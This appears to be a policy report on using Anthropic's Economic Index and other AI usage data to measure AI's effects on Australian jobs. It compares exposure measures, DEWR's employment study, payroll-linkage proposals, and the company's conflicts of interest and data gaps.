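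Theoretical capability is lower for healthcare practitioners, at 59.9 per cent, than for groups that work mainly at desks. Lifting, washing and examining patients produce no transcripts, and today's robots can do little of a nurse's job, even in highly controlled settings. Some of the most likely uses, such as turning a recorded consultation into clinical notes, come through specialist software. The Australian figures exclude API traffic, so they won't include this use even if the software runs on Claude.

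Finance looks like the best match for Claude, because bank and insurance staff work mostly with text, numbers and code. But its use may also be the hardest to identify, because the index divides bank work among business and financial operations, office support, sales and computing, all of which exist in other industries. Requests for financial guidance were 1.3 percentage points above their global share, but many could come from households deciding whether to refinance a mortgage.

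The Australian figures probably omit the banks' own use, because a large bank is more likely to buy business accounts or connect Claude to its own systems than to have staff use personal subscriptions. Worldwide, office and administrative tasks rose by three percentage points to 13 per cent of API traffic between August and November 2025. Anthropic suggests that businesses are automating routine back-office work, such as document processing. A bank could plausibly use Claude this way, but Australia's share of this traffic is unknown.

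### What extra data could repair

Anthropic could also have Claude classify each conversation by industry. Claude could often infer the industry from details such as haul trucks or hospital wards, and answer "unclear" otherwise. Publishing national figures for broad industries would carry little privacy risk. The risk grows when an analyst combines industry with place and task, since a region may have only one hospital or one smelter. The minimum of 15 conversations and five accounts wouldn't prevent an analyst from identifying a single employer, because all five accounts can belong to its employees. A safer rule would also set a minimum number of employers, but Anthropic can't count employers when people use personal accounts.

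Asking users directly would be more accurate. Anthropic's survey already records respondents' occupations and links their answers to their Claude sessions, so a question on industry would be easy to add. But the linked sample, about 9,700 people, is too small. If 1.6 per cent of them were Australian, there would be about 155 Australians, of whom perhaps three would work in mining. Anthropic would need 5,000 Australian respondents to reach 100 mining workers, assuming 2 per cent work in mining. Healthcare results would also need special care, because women make up most of that workforce but only 12 per cent of the linked sample. Respondents would give up some privacy by disclosing their employer's industry, but they could at least agree to it first.

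For business accounts and direct API traffic, Anthropic could use its customer records to assign each Australian customer an industry and publish total usage by sector, without having Claude infer anything from conversations. This would fill the largest gap in the financial data, but the obstacle is commercial secrecy. If one bank accounted for most of the sector's traffic, its competitors could roughly estimate its usage from the published total. Statistical agencies commonly withhold a figure when one contributor dominates it. Anthropic could do the same, or give the figures to a department in confidence.

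Customer records don't show which industries use software built on Claude. A Melbourne company that sells note-taking software to clinics would count as a technology firm, even if every request came from a doctor. Only the software company knows where its users work, so Anthropic would have to ask its customers to report their users' industries and countries. Anthropic would probably also need Amazon's and Google's cooperation for traffic through their cloud services.

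A larger sample would bring more rare tasks above the minimum without lowering that minimum. Four times as many conversations would give mining about 600 work conversations, or 30 for each of 20 tasks. Anthropic could get them by sampling more conversations from each period, which exposes more of them to automated analysis, or by pooling several periods, which makes the figures slower to reflect change. Jobs and Skills Australia faces a similar trade-off in its regional data, where it withholds some counts of fewer than ten people.

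More data from Anthropic would not cover drilling, shearing or lifting a patient. To study those tasks, an agency would have to ask employers what machines they use, or count the machines.

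## From exposure to effects on workers and jobs

Even a perfect count of Claude use in mines and banks would not show how that use affects workers' jobs. Exposure is the degree to which AI could do an occupation's tasks or speed them up, so an occupation can be highly exposed even if nobody in it has used a chatbot. Anthropic's measure, observed exposure, counts only tasks that people are seen giving to Claude at work.

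Displacement happens when an employer uses technology for tasks that workers used to do. An employment effect is the difference between the number of people who work in an occupation and the number who would work in it without AI. Nobody can count the second number, so researchers estimate it. According to lecture slides from MIT (2026), economists "habitually equate" exposure with job loss, although an exposed occupation may grow.

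### How an exposed occupation can grow

Suppose a software firm needs 100 hours to build a booking system, 50 for writing code and 50 for talking to the client, testing and fixing. AI halves the coding time, so the job now takes 75 hours. If the firm sells as many systems as before, it needs a quarter fewer programmer hours. If it cuts prices and orders rise by a third, it needs the same number of hours as before AI, and if orders rise by 40 per cent, it needs 5 per cent more.

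Cheaper output raises demand for the work that people still do, which DEWR calls the productivity effect. DEWR also describes a reinstatement effect, in which technology creates new tasks for people, such as checking what the AI wrote. Whether employment rises or falls depends on how these two effects compare with displacement.

Programmers are among the most exposed workers in Australia on both DEWR's main measure and Anthropic's. Yet 199,000 people worked as software and applications programmers in February 2026, about 40,000 (25 per cent) more than in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Employment can therefore grow in a highly exposed occupation, although this increase doesn't show that AI created jobs for programmers, since their numbers might have grown even faster without it.

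Pay can also move in the opposite direction from employment. The Economic Innovation Group's *The Last Ten Per Cent* explains that if AI takes over the hardest part of a job, more people can do what remains, so employment may rise while wages fall. If AI takes over the easy part, fewer people may qualify for the job, but those who do can earn more.

### How Anthropic builds observed exposure

In *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), Anthropic economists Massenkoff and McCrory set out the measure and tested it on American workers. They started with ratings published in 2023 by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who judged whether a language model could at least halve the time each O*NET task takes. A task scores 1 if the model could do this alone, 0.5 if it would need extra software, and 0 otherwise.

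They then counted a feasible task as covered if it appeared often enough in work-related Claude use in the index's August and November 2025 data. They gave automated use full weight and augmentative use half. They averaged the results across each occupation's tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on each task.

Here is how that might work for a bookkeeper, with invented figures:

| Task | Share of working time | Could a model double the speed alone? | Claude use at work | Weight | Contribution |
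|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering invoices | 30% | Yes | Frequent, automated | 1 | 0.30 |
| Chasing late payments | 20% | Yes | Frequent, augmentative | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Reconciling bank statements | 30% | Yes | Too rare to count | 0 | 0 |
| Banking cash and filing receipts | 20% | No | None | 0 | 0 |

The bookkeeper's theoretical exposure is 0.80, but her observed exposure is 0.40. Real tasks usually involve both kinds of use, so their weights would fall between 0.5 and 1.

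The score can jump for small reasons. If automated use for bank reconciliation rose from just below the minimum to just above it, observed exposure would rise from 0.40 to 0.70. If a new version of the classifier counted requests for a firmer letter as automation, observed exposure would rise from 0.40 to 0.50, even though bookkeepers were working as before.

A language model could in theory help with 94 per cent of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, but actual use of Claude covered only 33 per cent. Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75 per cent, and data entry workers scored 67 per cent. About 30 per cent of American workers, including cooks, mechanics and lifeguards, scored zero because their tasks appeared too rarely in the data.

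Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledged that the method involves judgement at every step, such as how much use is enough and how much less augmentation should count. They tried many alternatives, and the ranking of occupations barely changed. They also compared the scores with the US government's job projections for 2024 to 2034. For every ten percentage points of extra coverage, projected growth was 0.6 points lower, while the theoretical ratings alone showed no such relationship. This is weak support for the scores because the projections are forecasts, and Massenkoff and McCrory noted that such forecasts have added little beyond extending past trends.

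### Unemployment and hiring in the United States

To look for effects on workers, Massenkoff and McCrory matched the scores to the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the US unemployment rate. It records the previous occupation of unemployed people. They compared the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30 per cent with zero exposure, and checked whether the gap between the two groups' unemployment rates changed after ChatGPT's release. The comparison removes anything that affects both groups equally, such as a general slowdown.

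Unemployment among exposed workers rose slightly relative to the others, but the increase was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Setting the cut-off for "most exposed" anywhere from the top half to the top 5 per cent showed no sign of harm, and neither did data on unemployment insurance claims.

Massenkoff and McCrory estimated that the test could detect a relative rise in unemployment of about one percentage point, but it could miss anything smaller. It would detect a doubling from 3 to 6 per cent, which they compare to a Great Recession for white-collar workers. In an Australian labour force of about 15 million, one point among the most exposed quarter would be roughly 37,000 people. Australia's survey is smaller than the American one, so the smallest rise it could detect would probably be larger.

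The evidence on hiring of young workers was less reassuring. The share of people aged 22 to 25 who started a job in an occupation with no exposure held steady at about 2 per cent a month. From 2024, the monthly rate at which they started jobs in the most exposed occupations fell by about half a percentage point. Averaged over the period since ChatGPT's release, that rate was 14 per cent lower than in 2022. There was no such fall among workers over 25.

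Massenkoff and McCrory described the 14 per cent result as "just barely" statistically significant. The people who were not hired may have stayed in their old jobs, found different ones or gone back to study, and surveys often record job changes inaccurately. TechInformed reported that Anthropic corrected the chart of these results on 8 March, three days after publication, because the labels for the exposed and unexposed groups had been swapped.

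Even so, the finding is worth taking seriously because it fits other evidence. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied American payroll records and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations fell by 6 to 16 per cent, mostly because of slower hiring. Such a fall can easily go unnoticed in unemployment figures, since a graduate who has never had a job has no previous occupation to report.

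### Jobs and Skills Australia's exposure scores

Australia already had its own exposure scores. For its 2025 study of generative AI, Jobs and Skills Australia (JSA) asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to rate every task in the Australian occupation list from 0 to 1, once for automation and once for augmentation, defined as raising productivity or quality without reducing the labour required. JSA then averaged the ratings for each occupation. It adapted the method from the International Labour Organization.

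Child care centre managers have eight tasks. GPT-4 gave seven of them automation scores of 0.2 or 0.3, including supervising carers and liaising with parents, and gave record-keeping 0.7. The average, which counts each task equally, is 0.31. If a manager spent half the week on records, a time-weighted score would be about 0.48. JSA tested time weights across occupations and found that they made little difference overall, but they could matter for a particular job.

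Jobs and Skills Australia found that 4 per cent of the workforce was in occupations with high automation exposure (a score of at least 0.7) and 79 per cent was in occupations scoring below 0.5. It cautioned that the scores do not directly show effects on wages or employment. They are based on the assumption that every employer adopts the technology to its full potential, and they leave out laws, customs and the value people place on dealing with a human. The task descriptions date from 2013.

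An occupation's JSA score does not depend on whether its workers actually use AI. Anthropic's observed exposure is based on use of Claude, so it would eventually fall if workers stopped using Claude, but not if they stopped using another tool. If an insurer's call centre ran entirely on a rival's model, JSA's score would still reflect the risk to its staff, but Anthropic's measure would not include that use.

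Both measures rank keyboard operators and call centre workers among the five most exposed occupations. They differ more on manual work, where Anthropic's measure gives almost all occupations a zero but JSA's puts delivery drivers above average. Neither measure is current, because JSA's relies on a model from 2023 and the theoretical half of Anthropic's dates from the same year.

### DEWR's study of Australian employment

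DEWR's chief economist used JSA's scores to examine whether exposed occupations had grown more slowly since ChatGPT's release. The study covers 355 occupations over 45 quarters, from February 2015 to February 2026, so its data end before the government signed the MOU. Employment and hours data come from the ABS Labour Force Survey, and job advertisement data come from JSA's Internet Vacancy Index.

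Between November 2022 and February 2026, employment grew by 5.6 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 9.5 per cent in the least exposed fifth. The slowdown in the most exposed group came entirely after the start of 2024. Unemployment also rose more among people who had worked in the most exposed occupations. Their unemployment rate was 1.2 percentage points below that of the least exposed group in November 2022, and 0.2 points below it three years later.

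The most exposed fifth of occupations accounts for 27 per cent of employment, or about 4 million people. If it had grown as fast as the least exposed fifth, it would have roughly 150,000 more jobs, but the gap may not be due to AI alone. The least exposed group includes aged and disabled carers and electricians, whose numbers can rise for reasons unrelated to AI. The most exposed group includes many clerical jobs, which had been shrinking as a share of employment for years. More than half of its workers are women, compared with fewer than a third in the least exposed group.

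#### The statistical model

DEWR's model tries to separate a new effect from these older trends. In simplified form:

> log of expected employment = occupation constant + quarter constant + exposure × (*a* × quarters before ChatGPT + *b* × quarters after + *c*)

The occupation constant accounts for differences in occupation size, such as there being more accountants than actuaries. The quarter constant absorbs anything that affects every occupation equally. The coefficient *a* measures whether exposed occupations were already growing more slowly before the release, *b* measures whether they did so afterwards, and *c* allows for a sudden change in level after the release. The main result is the change in trend, *b* minus *a*.

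DEWR found no clear trend before ChatGPT and no sudden change in level. The trend changed by −0.0014 a quarter for an occupation whose exposure was one standard deviation above average. Over 13 quarters, that adds up to a shortfall of about 2 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 3.4 per cent. An occupation that would otherwise have grown from 10,000 to 10,600 people would have reached about 10,400 instead. This slower growth could have happened without any dismissals.

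DEWR also estimated the relationship separately for each quarter. It was significantly negative in six of the 13 quarters after ChatGPT's release and in one of the 31 before the reference quarter. It was clearest in the most recent data, as one would expect if firms took time to adopt AI.

DEWR then changed the model in many ways to test whether the result held, and the table shows some of the outcomes. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real relationship. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

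| Version of the model | Change in trend | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | Negative | 0.018 |
| "After" period starts a year later | More negative | 0.005 |
| COVID-19 period left out | Smaller, negative | 0.14 |
| Hours worked instead of employment | Similar, negative | 0.068 |
| Job advertisements instead of employment | Positive | 0.092 |
| Older US exposure scores, by Felten and colleagues | Smaller, negative | 0.25 |
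| Anthropic's observed exposure | Near zero | 0.95 |
| Ordinary least squares, a simpler method | Near zero | 0.996 |

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had good reasons to distrust the simpler method, which handles occupations of very different sizes poorly. It considered the results' dependence on the exposure measure the strongest reason for caution. On its summary page, it called the results "suggestive, not definitive", which seems right.

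#### What the test with Anthropic's data means

DEWR's full report therefore does use Anthropic's data. However, it uses the published observed exposure scores, which anyone can download, so the test is no evidence of data sharing under the MOU. The test also provides little evidence about Australian use of Claude, because the scores are for American occupations and draw partly on worldwide API traffic.

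The result near zero has at least two explanations. Job growth may be no slower where people use Claude most, in which case the JSA result could be a coincidence or reflect some other feature of clerical work. Or the scores may be a poor fit for the model. More than half of the American occupation codes score zero, so the measure can't distinguish between them, and the test leaves out the 91 Australian occupations without a score. Running the test with the JSA scores on the other 264 would help show how much the missing ones matter.

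#### Young workers

Young Australians had mostly done well in the job market. Employment of people aged 20 to 24 grew slightly faster than that of older people, partly because their population grew strongly. Unemployment among graduates of that age was 5.4 per cent, lower than at any time in the five years before COVID-19. The share of employed young graduates in degree-level occupations rose from 51.1 to 52.2 per cent. However, young graduates' advantage over non-graduates of the same age had narrowed.

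These results are compatible with the American evidence. Massenkoff and McCrory found slower hiring of young people into exposed occupations. DEWR looked at young people across all occupations, because the Australian survey is too small to divide reliably by both age and detailed occupation. For example, a graduate who became an electrician's apprentice because no accounting firm was hiring would count as a success in most of DEWR's youth figures.

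#### How the government presented the study

In *Australia's labour market remains resilient amid the rise of AI*, the employment minister, Rishworth, gave the 5.6 and 9.5 per cent figures but not the model's 2 per cent estimate. Rishworth also wrote that the study found "no significant impact on overall employment growth". The model can't establish this, because if AI had reduced employment equally in every occupation, the quarter constant would have absorbed the loss. DEWR bases its case that there has been no broad upheaval on general indicators, such as low unemployment, which can't show what would have happened without AI.

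DEWR plans quarterly updates, and other agencies have begun similar work. *Monitoring Early Effects of AI on the Labour Market* (Major, 2026) introduced a tool for the Reserve Bank of Australia that focuses on exposed occupations, young workers and graduates.

### From "Claude does this often" to "jobs are being lost"

Suppose a new edition of the index shows that Australians often use Claude for accounts clerks' tasks. An official could conclude from this that accounts clerks are losing their jobs only if all of the following were true.

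1. **The conversations are about those tasks.** Hand checks of the labels can establish this.
2. **Accounts clerks are the ones asking.** The task label can't show this, so Anthropic would have to survey enough Australian users about their jobs.
3. **Claude saves them working time.** A clerk might spend the time saved on checking Claude's entries, or send reminder letters that no one would have bothered to write before. The evidence needed is a measurement of how long the same work took with and without Claude, including corrections.
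4. **The savings are large enough to remove a position.** If each clerk in a team of five saves 10 per cent of the week, the employer gains half a position, scattered across five people. Some economists argue that employment may fall only once AI has reached every task in a job, because the remaining tasks still need someone. Testing this takes records of staff time across whole teams.
5. **The employer chooses to have fewer clerks.** It could take on more clients or move staff to other work instead. Payroll records would have to be compared with the firm's sales.
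6. **AI caused the reduction.** Higher interest rates or a lost contract can have the same result, so the official needs a comparison with similar clerks whose employers didn't adopt AI.
7. **Other jobs don't make up for the loss.** A clerk who moves straight into a better job has been displaced, but total employment hasn't fallen. Only records that follow people between employers can show this.

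The index helps with the first two steps and partly with the third. DEWR's study and Anthropic's own both relate exposure directly to employment, without observing what happens inside firms. Any relationship they find could have causes unrelated to Claude, and if they find none, the effect could have stopped at any step.

*Research into firms adopting AI*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, reports that Australian firms that adopted AI posted 36 per cent more job advertisements for non-AI roles over time than other firms, after allowing for size, industry and location. This counts against the idea that adopting AI leads directly to job cuts, but growing firms may simply have more money to spend on AI.

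For *AI has low impact on job vacancies in August* (2026), the Australian Bureau of Statistics asked employers directly whether AI had affected their number of vacancies. About 82 per cent said it had not, 4 per cent said it had reduced them and fewer than 1 per cent said it had increased them. In information media and telecommunications, 16 per cent reported a reduction. Xinhua's *Two-thirds of Australian businesses expect no AI impact on job vacancies* (2026) reported that 8 per cent of businesses expected fewer vacancies because of AI over the next 12 months and 1 per cent expected more. These are shares of businesses, so a bank that stopped hiring 500 graduates would count the same as a shop that decided against hiring a second bookkeeper. The figures also don't measure AI's effect on existing jobs.

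An article from the University of Sydney (2026) argued in April that the economy had "already moved into the displacement phase", citing American declines in customer support, administration and software jobs. Those declines matter, but they don't show what caused them, and Australian programmer numbers had risen. The University of Sydney's *The Wired Belt* offers a more plausible account, in which many jobs survive but lose some of their tasks. Employment counts would miss most of that change, though task data might capture some of it.

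Low usage in the index doesn't prove that an occupation is safe either, because employers may be replacing clerks with a rival's model.

### Joining the index to payroll records

The Labour Force Survey samples roughly 110 people from an occupation of 50,000, so a 2 per cent fall would reduce that number by about two.

Payroll records avoid this problem. In *Kookaburras in the Coal Mine?*, Gross linked occupations from the 2021 Census to information about employers and to Single Touch Payroll, through which employers report pay to the tax office. The records run to October 2025 and cover nearly all employees.

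Gross found no large disruption. Pay grew slightly less in more exposed occupations, by 0.83 percentage points since 2022 for each extra 0.1 of exposure. Hiring was also weaker, most clearly in clerical jobs such as payroll clerk and keyboard operator, and the pattern was much steeper for younger workers. This result for younger workers is closer to the American one than DEWR's youth figures are. Gross argues that Australia is a good place to look for these effects because Anthropic ranks Australians as heavy users of AI, but that ranking covers only Claude, which few Australians use.

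A study could join the index to these payroll records by occupation and month. Each month, Anthropic would supply the number of work-related Australian conversations for each occupation group, split into automation and augmentation, using the same definitions throughout. Researchers would need only these group totals, so nobody's conversations would be linked to their payslip.

The main test would be whether job starts slow in the months after Claude use rises in an occupation, compared with occupations where use stays flat. Researchers should also test whether hiring changes before Claude use rises, because employers who can't find clerks may turn to Claude. They should also compare the current usage figures with hiring in 2018 and 2019. If the occupations that now use Claude most were already hiring less then, AI can't have caused that earlier difference.

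Such a study could show whether changes in use come before changes in hiring, whether employers are recruiting less or dismissing more, and which age groups are affected. It would be much better placed than DEWR's to detect a slowdown among young clerks. Several things would remain out of reach:

- **Small changes in use.** If a monthly sample contained 7,400 Australian work conversations, as February's roughly did, the 22 occupation groups would average about 340 each. A change of less than about 15 per cent from one month to the next could be chance.
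- **The effect of Claude alone.** People probably take up Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot at similar times, so the study would at best measure AI use in general, with Claude as a rough guide to it.
- **People outside the payroll.** Many farmers and self-employed bookkeepers don't appear in it as employees.
- **New entrants' occupations.** A bookkeeper aged 23 in October 2025 was 18 or 19 at the 2021 Census, and may appear there as a student or a shop assistant. The 2026 Census should help once researchers can use it.
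- **Effects on the whole economy.** Comparing occupations shows only which did worse than others.

Linking Anthropic's business customers to their payroll records would bring the study closer to employers' decisions. Gross has already split workers by whether their 2022 employer reported using AI. Among those whose employer did, pay grew noticeably less in more exposed occupations, while at other firms it grew more in those occupations. Gross urges caution about this result, and firms that adopt AI differ from those that don't in ways payroll records can't fully capture.

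Only an experiment would remove that problem. A large employer could give its accounts teams access to Claude in random order, then compare hours, errors and hiring between teams that had it and teams still waiting. The result would be convincing evidence about that employer's staff, but it wouldn't include the effects on clerks at a competitor that lost business to that employer.

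## Relying on figures supplied by the company being measured

A payroll study like this would take its measure of AI use from Anthropic, a company that sells AI. This raises three issues: accuracy, coverage, and Anthropic's choice of what to measure and publish. The Economic Index may count Claude use accurately, but it leaves out use of other companies' AI, so it may not represent AI use as a whole. Anthropic could also publish favourable figures and omit unfavourable ones. An audit confirming that the counts were accurate would not fix the gap in coverage.

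### The case for using the index

SmartCompany's *Neural Notes* (2026) argued for the arrangement when the news broke. Australian debate had focused on principles and governance frameworks, with little direct evidence of how businesses use AI. Most analysis relied on surveys, lagging indicators or overseas research. Usage data could show sooner which kinds of work AI reaches first, and the columnist hoped it would force Canberra to "argue from data rather than vibes".

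The Australian Bureau of Statistics will probably publish its next detailed figures on business use of AI in mid-2028, while Anthropic published data for May 2026 in June. Even critics accept that chat logs have advantages. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) describes them as informative about what active users do, at a scale and frequency that surveys can't match. National surveys often have too few respondents to give a reliable rate for a detailed occupation.

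Anthropic also publishes its datasets and methods, which lets outsiders find faults. Yin and Ogut based much of their criticism on the public files. Outsiders could not check a table supplied in confidence.

It is not unusual for official statistics to rely on companies' records. The Australian Bureau of Statistics, for example, uses supermarkets' scanner data in the consumer price index. But the Bureau decides how to classify the products and prices in that data, whereas Anthropic classifies the data in its Economic Index itself.

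### What outsiders can't check

SmartCompany also pointed out that the index reflects Anthropic's own users, sorted the way the company chooses, and that this may shape how people see AI's economic impact. The column was too generous in saying that the index sorts activity by sector, which it doesn't do.

Anthropic's researchers measured the published error rates, using conversations that outsiders can't read. *AI and jobs* (2025), a research review, describes this as a general problem because detailed chat data stay with researchers at the AI companies, which limits independent validation. An economist in Canberra can recalculate the index's totals, but can't check whether a conversation labelled bookkeeping was about bookkeeping.

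*The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) provides an alternative index, built from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Its results broadly resembled Anthropic's first edition, but showed less educational use and more use in protective services, such as policing. Only 0.4 per cent of occupations showed AI use in at least three-quarters of their tasks, compared with Anthropic's 4 per cent. The number of tasks found depends on how many conversations researchers have and who wrote them, so this difference doesn't prove that Anthropic's labels were wrong.

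Using Claude to label conversations with Claude is a narrower worry, and it is also normal practice. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) reports that OpenAI used one of its own models to label ChatGPT messages. There is no obvious reason for a model's labels to be biased towards its maker when the task is to sort letters by topic, such as debts or holidays. The risk of bias is greater when Claude is used to judge whether Claude succeeded or how much time it saved. Anthropic could test for this by running another developer's open-weight model on the same conversations. Anyone can download such a model, so the text would not have to leave Anthropic's servers.

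### Anthropic's interests in Australia

During 2026 Anthropic had a stake in Australian decisions on copyright and data centres.

Developers generally need permission to train AI models on copyrighted material in Australia. In October 2025, the government ruled out an exception for text and data mining. According to Treasury, the Attorney-General's Department then consulted on whether to keep voluntary licences or adopt one of two schemes that would let developers pay for works without asking each owner.

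Deccan Chronicle reported that Treasury officials expected Anthropic to tell Chalmers that its investment in model development and data centres was "contingent on clarity of copyright settings". Anthropic argued that a "long tail" of small rights holders made it hard to identify owners and buy licences. The Lawyer Mag's *Anthropic ties $21.6bn Australian investment to copyright certainty* put the proposed investment at US$15 billion and reported that the company wanted clarity about its obligations but had not sought an outright exemption.

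Treasury did more than pass on Anthropic's case. It advised Chalmers to encourage the company to keep negotiating licences with large rights holders, and it disputed Anthropic's claim that American law was settled, pointing to 81 lawsuits there over AI and copyright.

The independent senator David Pocock called an alleged cabinet-level proposal to trade a copyright carve-out for at least $50 billion of data centre investment "the ultimate dirty deal". The government rejected his description as inaccurate. The Lawyer Mag reported this as a dispute about copyright, and it doesn't provide evidence about the index.

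On 16 September 2026 Queensland's premier, David Crisafulli, announced that Anthropic had signed an agreement for its first Australian data centre. Dunya News' *Anthropic signs deal for Australia data centre, govt says* (2026), a Reuters report, places the centre in the Western Downs, an energy-producing region inland from Brisbane. Anthropic will lease the centre in a digital park that the developer expects to open in 2027. The plans show four buildings, each with 36,000 square metres of data centre floor space. A month earlier, Albanese had promised national laws on data centres' water use, energy use and location.

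Anthropic was therefore offering evidence about AI's benefits to a government that was deciding rules for the company's buildings and reviewing the law on its training data. The MOU addresses part of this conflict. In the text published by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, it "does not confer any preferential treatment" in Commonwealth procurement, grants or regulatory decisions. This term does not mention new legislation, such as a copyright amendment, or cover Queensland's decisions. It limits only what Anthropic can expect from the Commonwealth and sets no standard for the independence of the data.

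Nothing in the released papers or the outside studies suggests that these interests altered the index's figures. Some evidence suggests that they did not. Anthropic reported Australia's fall to seventh place just before the signing, and its economists published the finding about weaker hiring of young Americans.

Anthropic's choice of what to highlight is easier to see. When it announced the MOU, it wrote that Australians used Claude for the most diverse range of tasks among English-speaking nations, with "sophisticated prompts" and for "high-skill tasks". The next sentence was about its plans for data centres. It listed everyday life last among the uses and left out its own country brief's finding that personal conversations slightly outnumbered work ones. Even if each statement is accurate, this selection could give a minister too favourable a picture.

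It is also hard to say which way Anthropic's interests would tilt the figures. A company selling AI gains if the data show large time savings. Because it also seeks public consent for data centres, it gains if few people seem to be losing work. But high exposure scores would support Amodei's warnings about entry-level jobs. Readers therefore can't correct for bias by adjusting every figure downward.

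A company can also introduce bias when it interprets its figures. Microsoft's *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimated that 36.6 per cent of work in banking consists of activities that did not appear in its data on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the company's workplace assistant. The paper treats such gaps as a possible "next frontier" for adoption. An employment department might reasonably see them as work that AI does badly, or that banks don't trust it to do.

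### Claude compared with ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini

The best test of whether Claude use represents AI use in general is to compare it with use of other products and with a survey of workers. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) makes both comparisons across 332 types of work activity from O\*NET. The table gives the share of AI use for the largest activity in each source.

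| Activity | Claude | ChatGPT | Microsoft Copilot | Survey of US workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designing computer systems or applications | 16.7% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 2.0% |
| Editing written materials | 3.7% | 15.1% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| Gathering information from physical or electronic sources | 0.7% | 3.5% | 23.2% | 0.5% |
| Directing an organisation's operations | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.1% |

The correlation between Claude's shares and ChatGPT's was 0.38, and between Claude's and Copilot's it was 0.08, where 1 means a perfect match in pattern and 0 means no relationship. These figures are low because of a few very large categories. When Bick and colleagues compared only how the activities ranked from most to least common, the correlations between the three products were 0.62 to 0.69. The companies' data are therefore fairly consistent in how they rank activities, but not in the share each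 activity accounts for.

Combining the activities into nine groups raised the correlation between Claude and ChatGPT to 0.94, but the correlation between Claude and Copilot stayed at 0.04. Some of the remaining difference may come from timing and method. The Claude data came from the March 2025 release and the ChatGPT data from February 2026. OpenAI labels single messages, while Anthropic labels whole conversations.

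#### Why the survey looks so different

The survey covered about 5,000 American adults in each of four waves between August 2025 and May 2026. Workers saw up to ten important tasks for their occupation and ticked the ones they did and the ones they regularly used AI for. Because the researchers started from the person's job, they could count a lawyer's editing as drafting legal documents, whereas a model given only the chat may label it as editing.

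Only 2.4 per cent of American workers are in occupations for which O\*NET lists editing, but far more people edit in other jobs. Bick and colleagues conclude that chats from many occupations are grouped under generic labels, so occupational figures built from chats are likely to be inaccurate. Their warning covers the data behind Massenkoff and McCrory's measure of observed exposure.

The survey depends on memory and misses AI that people don't notice inside other software. It also counts a worker's use of AI for a task only once, so a programmer who sends Claude 200 requests a week counts the same as one who sends two. The survey would therefore give coding a smaller share than chat logs do, even if every label were correct.

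#### Whose work the logs contain

Yin and Ogut examined a different problem, which is that some occupations are far more prominent on Claude than in the workforce. Computer and mathematical occupations accounted for 32 per cent of consumer conversations but 3.4 per cent of American jobs, while food preparation accounted for 0.7 per cent of conversations and 8.8 per cent of jobs.

When Massenkoff and McCrory's exposure scores were recalculated using each occupation's share of employment instead of its share of Claude conversations, customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers replaced statistical assistants, programmers and actuaries as the most exposed occupations. The link with official job projections also weakened. Occupations one standard deviation more exposed had projected growth 0.70 percentage points lower under the original scores, but only 0.38 points lower under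 the recalculated ones.

This is a serious problem for anyone using the scores to decide which Australian workers need help. It may be another reason that DEWR's test found no relationship between Anthropic's scores and employment.

Yin and Ogut go too far, though, in treating the differences as evidence of who uses Claude. The index assigns occupations based on tasks, and Anthropic's survey showed that managers mostly ask about other people's tasks. When Yin and Ogut replaced consumer data with API data, the estimated employment effect changed from negative to positive. They attribute this change to different users, but the positive estimates were not statistically significant, and the API data count single requests instead of whole conversations.

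#### Newer figures from other companies

Microsoft's workplace data show how much AI use varies by product. Counts and colleagues estimated that 82 to 89 per cent of Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat use was for work, compared with 46 per cent of Australian conversations with Claude. In February 2026 almost a quarter of prompts asked Copilot to edit text. Programming made up 9 per cent of prompts in manufacturing and 5 per cent in consulting. Writing was also the most common work use of ChatGPT. An agency that relied only on data about Claude would overestimate how much people use AI for coding and underestimate how much they use it for editing.

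OpenAI's and Google's figures have gaps like Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) runs to September 2026 but excludes business accounts and Codex, its coding tool. OpenAI warns that the data therefore probably understates business and technical use. Google's study, by Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026), covers 15 million interactions with the Gemini app, its API and Google's AI search mode. The study excludes Google's enterprise products and Workspace office software, according to the company's *Understanding the AI economy*.

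Google and Anthropic report quite similar figures for the share of an occupation's tasks that involve AI. TechInformed's *Google finds that Gemini is reaching majority of jobs* reported that 21 per cent of tasks passed Google's threshold in the median occupation with recorded Gemini use. Anthropic found use in at least a quarter of tasks for 49 per cent of occupations, which implies a median just under 25 per cent. The similarity may be partly luck, since Anthropic pooled more than a year of samples and Google used two weeks.

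Google and Anthropic seem to differ more on automation. Axios' *Google* (2026) reported that less than 10 per cent of Gemini interactions appeared to be aimed at automating non-routine cognitive work, and that Anthropic had found more automation. But Google's figure covers only one kind of work, so it isn't directly comparable with the 45 per cent Anthropic reported for all Claude.ai conversations in November 2025.

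Australia's international rank also depends on which company does the ranking. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026) put Australia 11th for AI adoption in the first half of 2025, four places behind New Zealand. Anthropic ranked Australia third for Claude use in August 2025, just ahead of New Zealand.

### What each remedy would fix

| Remedy | Accuracy of labels | Coverage of AI use | Choice of what to publish |
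|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audit of the labels | Yes, where the transcript is enough | No | No |
| Matching tables from several companies | Only with a shared test | Much better | Partly |
| Access for official statisticians | Mostly | Only companies that take part | Yes |
| Collection under statistical law | Mostly | All companies the law can reach | Yes |

An audit would be the quickest option to arrange. The original check of 150 labels left a margin of error of five or six percentage points. Checking about 1,200 labels would reduce it to two points, but reaching that precision for each of the 22 occupation groups would take up to 26,000. The auditors would need permission to read the conversations, and they couldn't tell a lawyer's editing from an editor's without knowing the user's job. A better audit would use chats from people who have told Anthropic their occupation and agreed to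 have their chats checked.

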